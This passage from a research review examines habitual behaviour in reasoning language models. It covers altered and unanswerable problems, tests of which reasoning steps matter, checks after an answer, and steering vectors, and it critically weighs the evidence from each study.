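This is the best evidence so far that outcome reward strengthens checks that come too late to help, but it is correlational, as is the arithmetic. A failed attempt may switch between several candidate answers and so repeat its last one less often. Repetition would then be a by-product of success, though GRPO would still reinforce it. Wei, Shi and colleagues also allow that some of the text after the first correct answer may be useful, since that answer may first appear in the middle of an unfinished calculation.

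Their remedy directly changes how credit is assigned. When the model continues after reaching a correct answer, the method finds a safe place to stop, has the model finish from there, and keeps the shorter version only if its answer is still correct. In training, the shortened version scores 1, the original scores 0 if it was correct, and any wrong answer scores −1. The method also keeps the original's lower score from counting against the reasoning that the two versions share, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the steps that led to the answer. The trained models wrote less on mathematics, science and programming problems while performing about as well, and most of the reduction came after the answer had appeared. This is expected if shared credit was sustaining the late checks, but rewarding any correct early stop would probably shorten them whatever their cause.

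## Tests with altered problems and instructions

The closest equivalent of outcome devaluation for a reasoning model is an altered problem. The experimenter takes a problem that probably appeared many times in the model's training and changes a detail so that the usual method gives a wrong answer or is no longer allowed.

The changed detail corresponds to the sickness in the rat experiments, and the model receives no reward during the test. The results are harder to interpret than a rat's because experimenters can watch the rat refuse the food, but a model is only given a sentence and may not have encoded the change.

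### Familiar problems with a new condition

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built a set of 164 altered problems. For the math problems, they took 90 from AIME and 130 of the hardest from MATH-500, and had GPT-4o-mini propose five unusual variants of each. A stronger model, o4-mini, filtered out variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the rest. Of the 1,100 variants, 84 passed both checks. The other 80 items are classic puzzles changed so that the answer is trivial. For example, a gardener must measure exactly three gallons of water using jugs, one of which holds three gallons.

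One mathematics item asks for the minimum of x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴, where x, y and z are positive and xyz = 2. Without any further condition, a standard trick solves it. Split 4y² into 2y² + 2y², and use the rule that the average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean:

x⁴ + 2y² + 2y² + 4z⁴ ≥ 4 · (16 · x⁴y⁴z⁴)^(1/4) = 8xyz = 16

The sum reaches 16 only when all four terms are equal, at x = √2, y = √2 and z = 1. The altered problem adds the condition x = 1, so the sum can no longer equal 16. With x = 1, y = 2/z and the expression becomes 1 + 16/z² + 4z⁴. Its derivative is zero when z⁶ = 2, and the minimum is 1 + 12 · 2^(2/3), or about 20.05. A model that applies the standard trick and ignores the new condition will answer 16.

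A reasoning model can reinterpret a condition stated in a problem, as one did with an altered puzzle about rabbits. In the original, each pair of rabbits matures and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without long reasoning gave that answer. The reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and used the Fibonacci sequence again.

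Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning. Another language model judged whether the opening paragraphs of each attempt took account of the altered conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the attempts it judged to have done so.

| Model | Puzzles, without long reasoning | Puzzles, with | Altered AIME, without | Altered AIME, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
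| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 24.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 | 58.6 | 50.5 |

Long reasoning roughly halved the Qwen3 models' scores on the puzzles but made almost no difference to Gemini's. Only 34 altered AIME problems passed the filter, so each AIME figure is uncertain by about seven points, and several of the gaps may be due to chance. The drop in scores evidently depends on how developers trained the model, so long reasoning doesn't inevitably cause it.

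Training that rewards correct answers may make models worse at solving altered problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.0% on the altered AIME problems, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from it with a simple reward for correct answers, scored 47.5%. On the altered MATH problems, the gap was under five points.

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds. In interpretation overload, the model tries one reading of the question after another and never settles on the plain one. In input distrust, it treats the question as containing a typo or a mistranslation. One question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle of moving discs between pegs), but the model treated this as a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In partial instruction attention, the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent.

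Interpretation overload and input distrust involve the same moves that Marjanović and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1's reconstruction stage, where the model reopens a question it has already settled. Reopening a question at worst wastes tokens on an ordinary problem, but on an altered one it gives the model another chance to drop the unusual condition. The researchers found that in failed attempts, the share of paragraphs closer to the original problem's solution grew as the reasoning went on. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the originals from 75.4% to 31.1%.

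Reasoning length alone doesn't explain the errors, since OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered MATH problems at its highest reasoning effort (53.5%) than at its lowest (39.1%).

### Riddles without a trick

A small change to a riddle's wording can greatly change the method needed to solve it. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and edited each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The expected answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

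Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 adults at Princeton University answered six questions each. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while the people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

The researchers also tested how well each model remembered the original riddles, by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This resembles Adams's finding that rats formed a habit only after extensive training. But memory of the text is only a rough measure of training, and the models differ in many other ways.

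The human comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the participants apparently didn't know the riddles and so had no stored answer to suppress. People who have just practised a method, as in Luchins's water-jar experiments, are a fairer comparison for a model that has seen a riddle hundreds of times.

No model in this study used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results are about the models' immediate choice of approach. They support the idea that a cue (the look of a riddle) selects a way of thinking, but they can't show whether long reasoning would have corrected the choice or made things worse, as it did for Qwen3 on the puzzles.

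### Questions that cannot be answered

No method can solve a problem that lacks necessary information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted one number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and checked that the problems no longer had a definite answer. The best response is to point out the gap and stop. The table gives average response lengths for the intact and altered problems, and how often the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

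| Model | Tokens, intact | Tokens, altered | Identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When problems lacked information needed to solve them, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as usual, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are not reasoning models, wrote no more than usual. Most of the reasoning models were worse at identifying the missing information, although o1 did best of all. DeepSeek-R1's use of "alternatively" rose from 1.7 to 16.9 times per response, and its use of "wait" rose from 3.5 to 14.4. When asked for the value of a with no other information, it thought for several minutes and answered 2.

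The extra length complicates the idea that the models follow a fixed routine. A model that ignored the missing number would write about as much as usual, so these models evidently reacted to it. Fan and colleagues found that R1 expressed doubt about whether the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average at the second step, but then kept going. The fixed part seems to be the assumption that the question has an answer, and the model responds to difficulty by repeating the same kinds of steps.

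The researchers suspect that training did too little to limit response length. GRPO may also contribute. If every training question has an answer, a response that declines to give one always scores zero, so training makes declining less likely whenever another attempt at the question succeeds. A model can also learn the behaviour from a few examples. After Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, the model wrote much longer answers to arithmetic problems and identified fewer of the gaps in them.

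### Problems with several solutions

Long reasoning does better when the altered task calls for more exploration. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem, whereas most mathematical training asks for one answer. Some problems were about timetables, and others asked for all the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. For example, three subsets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 6: {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. A model that finds only one of them but says it is 95% confident that its list is complete has a recall of 33% and is badly overconfident.

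The researchers compared short and long reasoning in three families of models. With short reasoning, the gap between stated confidence and recall averaged more than 78 percentage points on the timetables. With long reasoning, the gap was at least 18 points smaller in every family, and the models found more of the solutions. They also became less confident on harder problems, whereas with short reasoning their confidence stayed high as recall fell.

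This result counts against the view that long reasoning just makes models more rigid. The tendency to try another approach after finding an answer is wasteful when the sum is 2 + 3 and harmful when the rabbits are infertile, but this task requires it. A cached habit can therefore look flexible or rigid depending on whether it suits the task. Long reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still found only about 10% of the timetable solutions. Combining the answers from 32 separate attempts raised this to about 50%, so the model could evidently reach many solutions that it didn't look for in a single attempt.

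When Guan and colleagues added a remark that there might be other solutions, models using short reasoning found more of them. Here, stopping early was a default that a cue could override, which fits the weak version of the claim about habits better than the strong one.

### Misprint, misreading or lack of ability

A model could fail an altered problem without having any habit. It might misread the change, take it for a misprint, or be unable to solve the new problem. It might also understand the words but guess that the questioner wanted something else.

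Suspecting a misprint is often sensible, since a question about permanently infertile rabbits multiplying is more likely to be a mistake than a trap. Jang and colleagues therefore tested three versions of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. Depending on the version, the score rose from 33.3% to between 38.2% and 45.3% on the altered AIME problems, and from 34.6% to between 37.8% and 46.9% on the altered MATH problems. So suspicion of a misprint probably explains some of the failures, but the model still scored far below its results on the original problems (75.4% and 88.0%). Persisting after an explicit instruction is one mark of a habit. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* similarly finds that reasoning models follow instructions about how to word their reasoning far less often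 than instructions about their answers.

To allow for misreading, Jang and colleagues counted only the attempts whose first 15 paragraphs took account of the altered conditions. This control is fairly loose, because the judging model only had to decide whether part of the text resembled the correct solution. It reverses the ranking on the puzzles, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B when all attempts counted (38.4% against 30.2%) but slightly lower after the adjustment. The gap between the two modes of Qwen3-32B exists even without the adjustment (67.7% against 37.2%). R1's output is more direct evidence, because R1 wrote down early doubts about the missing numbers and then carried on.

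Lack of ability is a weak explanation for the puzzle results, since the same Qwen3 network solved most of the puzzles with long reasoning switched off. It is harder to rule out for the mathematics, where a new condition can make a problem harder. The mathematics answer key also contains errors. For one sample problem, (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, it gives the solutions 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the numbers 1 to 9, and the key gives 1/36, although 6/504, or 1/84, is possible. A model that checked its work carefully would lose marks on both. If such errors are common in the set, they could account for part of the reasoning models' disadvantage in mathematics, though not on the puzzles.

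Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed several of these explanations at once in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Their prompt told models to add no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if the problem lacked information, which leaves little room for a helpful guess about what the questioner meant. Five small open models still answered or ran out of tokens on 46% to 83% of the unanswerable competition problems. The larger Qwen3 model did best.

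The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model answered at least once that it didn't know, though repeated interruptions gave it many chances to do so. It could also often identify what was wrong with the question, but this test was easier because the researchers told it that the question was unanswerable and asked only for the reason. Still, a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could also tell answerable from unanswerable questions, usually with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning, so the information was present in the network even though the model failed to act on it.

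The explanation that the model guesses what the questioner wants is most plausible for the riddles. Asking "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, and a model that looks for a trick may be responding to that. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be rational, since riddles in the training text rarely have literal answers, but argue that the model still fails to examine what the question requires. This failure may not be a habit, because a model that expects a trick could be in the same position as the people in the devaluation experiments who had misunderstood their instructions. Qwen3's results on the puzzles and on the unanswerable questions with an explicit way out are better evidence of habit, because the instructions in those tests leave less to guess.

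### Whether newer models still fail

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. In February 2026, a new altered problem spread on social media, asking whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) gives examples of Gemini and DeepSeek still recommending walking.

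A model may give the wrong answer to a problem it can solve. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 trials with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

A correct answer can also mislead. A model that always says "drive" gets the car-wash question right without considering where the car is. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which a person can easily carry. They scored each model by its selectivity:

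S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that option when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but chose the same option 18% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.88. The human raters scored 0.87, which is probably too high because the researchers used their ratings to select the questions.

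Newer models therefore still make mistakes of this kind, but often in the opposite direction, by meeting requirements that don't exist. Training models on trick questions would do little good if they came to expect a trick everywhere. A good score on altered problems alone also proves little, because a model that always read questions literally would do very well on the riddles without tricks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both versions, with 96% on the originals and 86% on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% and 35%.

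Li and colleagues also measured how the preference for walking changed with distance in seven open models. All seven treated the trip to the car wash much like a trip to a coffee shop, and their preference for walking faded as the distance grew. The need to bring the car should have settled the question, but it only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Distance was clearly a cue that drove the decision, though it should have played no part. The researchers made these models answer immediately, however, so the result describes their direct responses and not their reasoning.

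In the test with 100 pairs, the models ran at their default settings, and DeepSeek-R1 came second of ten with a selectivity of 0.84. It noticed everyday requirements even with its long reasoning, though it had trouble with missing numbers. The study did not compare the same model with long reasoning on and off, so it can't show whether long reasoning still hurts the newest models as much as it hurt Qwen3 on the puzzles.

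## Interventions on reasoning steps and on the network

Testing a model on altered problems shows when its usual method leads to a wrong answer, but not which sentences of its reasoning produced that answer. To identify those sentences, researchers change a sentence, or the activity inside the network as the model writes, and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues measured how much a chain of thought mattered as a whole by cutting it short. A chain that matters as a whole can still contain many decorative steps, which are written steps that can be removed or altered without changing the answer.

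### Altering one step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test one sentence of a reasoning chain at a time. They shift each number in the sentence by a random amount of up to three, so that the wording and length barely change. If the sentence contains no numbers, they delete it. They then stop the chain there, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave at the end of its full chain.

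They run this comparison in two settings. In the intact setting, everything before the sentence stays as the model wrote it, so a fall in probability means that the model needed the sentence. In the disturbed setting, they also alter the numbers in all the earlier sentences. If the original sentence still makes the answer much more probable than the altered one does, it can lead the model to the answer without correct support. The True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

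TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P₁(s) − P₁(s′)| + |P₀(s) − P₀(s′)| )

The original sentence is s, and the altered one is s′. P₁ is the probability of the final answer with the earlier text intact, and P₀ is its probability with the earlier text disturbed. The score uses absolute values because a sentence that misleads the model has also influenced it. Suppose that with the earlier text intact, the answer has a probability of 0.95 with the original sentence and 0.93 with the altered one, and that with the earlier text disturbed, these fall to 0.60 and 0.10. The score is ½ · (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. The intact setting alone would show a difference of only 0.02, which would suggest that the sentence had almost no influence.

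Most sentences score very low. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's sentences on AIME problems averaged about 0.03, with only 6.4% above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues count a sentence as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By that standard, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's sentences on MATH problems were decorative, as were about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring sentences were intermediate calculations, and some were checks.

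In one example, Nemotron3-Nano had to simplify sec x / sin x − sin x / cos x. It put both terms over a common denominator and correctly got cot x. It then wrote "Check" and repeated the algebra. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the check, changing a 1 to a 4 and altering several exponents. The probability the model assigned to cot x changed by less than one part in a hundred billion in both settings.

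Another example comes closer to the devaluation test. A model asked for the side of an octagon to the nearest hundredth of an inch calculated 4.142 and rounded it to 4.14. Then it wrote "Wait, but let me compute" the value more accurately, got 4.1421356, and rounded to 4.14 again. This was a habitual check in the full sense, because the model had already written 4.142, and more decimal places could not have changed how that rounded.

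The score probably inflates the count of decorative steps, because Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer immediately after the sentence they are testing. Early in a long calculation, the model may not yet be able to give the final answer, so the answer's probability will be near zero whether or not the sentence is correct. An essential early step could therefore score zero. Later sentences did score higher on average, as one would expect if this happens often. Zhao and colleagues call the score a probe that may miss some causal pathways.

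They also deleted the lowest-scoring sentences to test whether the model needed them. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its sentences, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring ones were deleted instead. This is weaker support than it seems, because the remaining sentences may state the answer or the last result before it.

Retraining is a better test because the model must then find the answer itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.) On GSM8K, which the training did not include, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with a fifth fewer tokens. So much of the text was unnecessary, though less than the share of low-scoring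 sentences suggests.

### Steps that back each other up

Removing one step at a time can make useful steps look useless. Suppose a chain computes 17 × 6 = 102 on one line and again on a later one. If an experimenter deletes only one of these lines, the model can still read 102 from the other, so neither line seems necessary. Deleting both might ruin the answer. Zhao and colleagues' disturbed setting partly addresses this, because it corrupts the earlier copy and shows whether the model can use the later one.

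In the preprint *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and ask the model to answer again. They test 16 models, including several with private weights, on tasks ranging from school arithmetic to judging whether a film review is positive. Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also show the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences from which the model recovers the answer.

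On GSM8K, necessity was 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.4 and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

They reject the objection about redundancy. If a model has k independent routes to its answer, they argue, a deletion can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would imply a thousand routes. This doesn't follow, because with only two complete routes, no single deletion changes the answer and necessity is already zero. A model can also answer an easy question by rereading it, since it stays in the prompt.

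The conclusion about reinforcement learning is unreliable for several reasons. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its three "RL-trained" models are versions of Qwen and Llama that learned to reason by imitating R1 rather than through reinforcement learning of their own. The preprint classifies Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained by reinforcement because of how it behaved in the experiment, which assumes what the comparison was meant to show. A correction to the program that reads the answers changed Claude's measured necessity on one task from 73% to 3.5%.

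The figures for o4-mini have a more serious problem. Given a film review and one sentence of reasoning, the model repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, when guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. The program was probably failing to find an answer. If it counted missing answers as changed ones, that would also explain the high necessity. This error would raise necessity, so it can't explain the low figures for Claude and GPT-5.4. Those figures suggest that these models rarely depend on any single sentence of reasoning when the question is easy, but they can't show whether the reasoning as a whole affected the answer.

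### How often a second look changes the answer

Checks are the steps most likely to be habitual, and we can measure their effect by comparing the answers before and after them. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 attempts by each model. Another language model marked every place where a chain reached a possible answer. The researchers treated the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers.

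More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, right or wrong. In most of the models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Reflection can be useful even if it rarely changes an answer, so these figures don't show that it is worthless. Suppose a model gets 2 answers in 100 wrong, and checking corrects one of them. Only one answer changes, but accuracy rises from 98% to 99%.

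The value of a check also depends on how often it does harm. Let q be the chance that the first answer is wrong, m the chance that a check mends a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is:

gain = q · m − (1 − q) · b

With q = 0.02, m = 0.5 and b = 0, the gain is one point, as in the example. If checking also turns one right answer in a hundred wrong, the gain falls to 0.02 of a point, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. The improvements that Kang and colleagues report already subtract any such losses. Whether a gain of one to four points justifies using up to half of the tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be, so it may be justified for a proof but not for a casual question.

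The better evidence of habit is where the reflections occur. Kang and colleagues found more of them per response on the easier sets, where the first answer is less likely to need mending, just as Chen and colleagues had found more complete solutions on easier problems. (A second look at an easy problem is cheap, which might excuse some of the extra checks, but it also has less to find.)

When Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning after a few plausible answers had appeared, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell by up to 2.9%, so the omitted reflections had evidently helped somewhat.

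Training on reflections can also improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models to imitate reasoning that had been cut off at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Every version of the training set had the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest chains were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suggest that the extra reflections showed the models more ways of approaching a problem. A repeated check may therefore be useful for training even if it does little to help solve the original problem.

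### Checking without looking

How much checking helps depends on whether the model can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Five of the models had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and the developers of those five had reported "aha moments", points where a model stops to correct itself.

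The researchers used GPT-4o to flag responses that contained backtracking or verification. Depending on the model, between 28.1% and 65.5% of the flagged answers were correct, fairly close to the same models' overall accuracy on a set of geometry questions. They conclude that such aha moments bring no measurable gain. But they did not intervene on the reasoning, and models may well backtrack more on questions they find hard, which would hide a benefit.

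In their other tests, which are more informative, each model answered a question four or eight times. The final answer was either the most common one or the one the model chose as best after reading its own answers. Voting usually did better. VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 46.4% on the geometry questions by voting over four answers but 27.5% by choosing among them, well below the 44.2% it scored with a single answer. So these models could often have been more accurate if the tokens they used for checking had gone to independent attempts instead.

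Wu, Li and colleagues then removed the picture while the model was choosing. A model that needs the diagram should do worse without it, but VLAA-Thinker-3B improved from 27.5% to 31.6%, and R1-VL-7B improved from 59.3% to 63.8% on a broader set of visual questions. Other models got worse. For example, VLAA-Thinker-7B fell from 65.5% to 58.2% on the broader set. So at least some of these models were writing verdicts about geometry without making good use of the diagram.

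The researchers attribute part of the poor judging to the models' tendency to solve the question again when the prompt told them to choose among existing answers. That looks like a habit, but the models may have misread the instructions, as small models often do. They date from 2025 and have only 2 to 7 billion parameters.

### Steering vectors

Changing the text of a model's reasoning shows which sentences matter, but not what inside the network makes the model check its work or backtrack. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two lists as a direction in that space.

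A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations. The usual recipe is to average the activations where the behaviour occurs and subtract the average over all the text:

v = mean(activations at backtracking) − mean(activations everywhere)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0), and adding it would raise the first number. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made such vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. They used chains that models trained to imitate R1 had written for 500 tasks. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. These patterns in reasoning text therefore correspond to something in the network that researchers can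 turn up or down. This doesn't prove that the network uses the same direction when nobody intervenes.

Zhao and colleagues used the method on decorative steps. They made a vector by subtracting the average activations of sentences that scored zero from those of sentences that scored at least 0.9. In cases where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had answered correctly despite a corrupted sentence, adding the vector to that sentence made the answer wrong 55.0% of the time on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same size. In the similar Llama model, the rate was only 17.6%, compared with 3.5% for a random vector. These results are from whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat inflated.

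The experimenters also examined checks that a model had written and then ignored. They corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model followed the corrupted steps to a wrong answer. Adding the vector to the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers. The ignored check therefore contained the information needed for a correct answer, and the network could use it but normally didn't.

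This is some of the strongest evidence that a check can be ornamental, because the check fails when there is an error to catch. However, the test is harsher than real use because the model wrote the check when there was no error to find. After the corruption, it faced many sentences that supported one result and a few that supported another, so siding with the majority was not unreasonable. A model that had made the error itself might have written a different check and acted on it.

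### A base model with borrowed timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid of two models to test whether reinforcement adds new skills (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*). A base model generates every word, and a reasoning model trained from it determines only when to intervene and which operation to trigger.

The researchers began by sorting the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 kinds, using a small network that groups sentences by their activations. The kinds include operations such as verifying a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a steering vector that makes the base model perform it. The hybrid then writes as follows:

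1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations show which kind of operation is most active.
4. The program adds the vector for that operation to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes, (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base). The table gives some results on MATH-500. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

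| Base model | Reasoning model | How it learned | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reward | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reward | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

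Across three test sets, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reward alone. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the four models that imitated R1, but their results average closer to 8% over all three sets. In the reward-trained pairs, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

These figures suggest that the base model's own weights produced the solutions, since a handful of vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of mathematics problems. The base model must therefore already have been able to verify, set subgoals and so on. Reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to do so. Imitating a stronger model apparently also taught it new operations, which the base model could not perform when cued.

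Both the choice of operation and its timing mattered. In tests on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the complete hybrid closed about 77% of the gap. Triggering a random operation at the right moments closed 20% to 28%. Steering at random moments closed 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse than its base. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made both models worse.

This fits the pattern selection that Chen, Li and Zou observed, and the effect of opening a response with "Okay".

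The larger models, ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B, closed 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two harder sets, so much of their improvement there remains unexplained. The researchers also fitted the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next words and ran that model alongside the base model throughout, so some of what the reasoning model had learned may have passed into the hybrid. "Mainly teaches when" is a fair description of the small models on school arithmetic, but it explains perhaps about half of the large models' improvement on competition problems.

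### An old signal for backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked more closely at backtracking. They ran reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through both that model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a steering vector for backtracking from each model's activations. They used activations from tokens 8 to 13 places before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, so the vectors reflect what leads up to backtracking.

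The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means that they point the same way. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so the base model already had something close to the direction that the reasoning model uses.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector didn't directly make words such as "wait" more likely, so it seems to represent something more abstract that precedes the decision to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that training connected this existing signal to a new response.

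If so, learning to backtrack looks much like learning a cue. The base model already represented something about the text, and training made the model use it. The training here was by imitation rather than reward. The failure to make the base model backtrack is consistent with the hybrid experiment, in which base models could not reproduce much of what imitation had taught.

The evidence covers a single small model. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", which would miss any backtracking that a base model expressed in other words. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The direction is probably one of several signals that work together.

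### Whether a learned trigger is a habit

A sense of when to reason that is learned in training has the first feature of a habit, because a cue triggers it, but it can still be flexible. A learned trigger is flexible to the extent that its cue indicates whether the operation would help in the present case. For example, one pupil might recheck every sum on reaching the end of a line, while another rechecks when an answer looks too large for the numbers that went into it. Both learned to do this, and neither calculates whether a check is worthwhile, but only the second pupil's checks depend on how likely a mistake is.

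By this standard, the triggers in the hybrid are fairly flexible. Random choices of operation closed less of the gap than the learned ones, so the reasoning models had learned to match the operation to the state of the work, at least on mathematics resembling their training problems.

Checks made after an answer look much more like the first pupil's. Models make more of these checks on easier problems, sometimes repeat a calculation whose result can't matter, and can disregard a correct check when the earlier steps are wrong. The appearance of an answer seems to trigger the checks, whether or not there is reason to doubt it. So a model can work towards an answer flexibly and still check it out of habit.

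Even a well-matched trigger is flexible only while its cue coincides with the benefit of checking. A direct test would separate the two, for instance by truthfully telling a model that a calculator has confirmed its result, then measuring whether the internal signal for checking still rises and whether the model still checks. These experiments changed the steps or the signals but not the value of checking, so none of them ran this test.

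## Distilling written reasoning into computation without words

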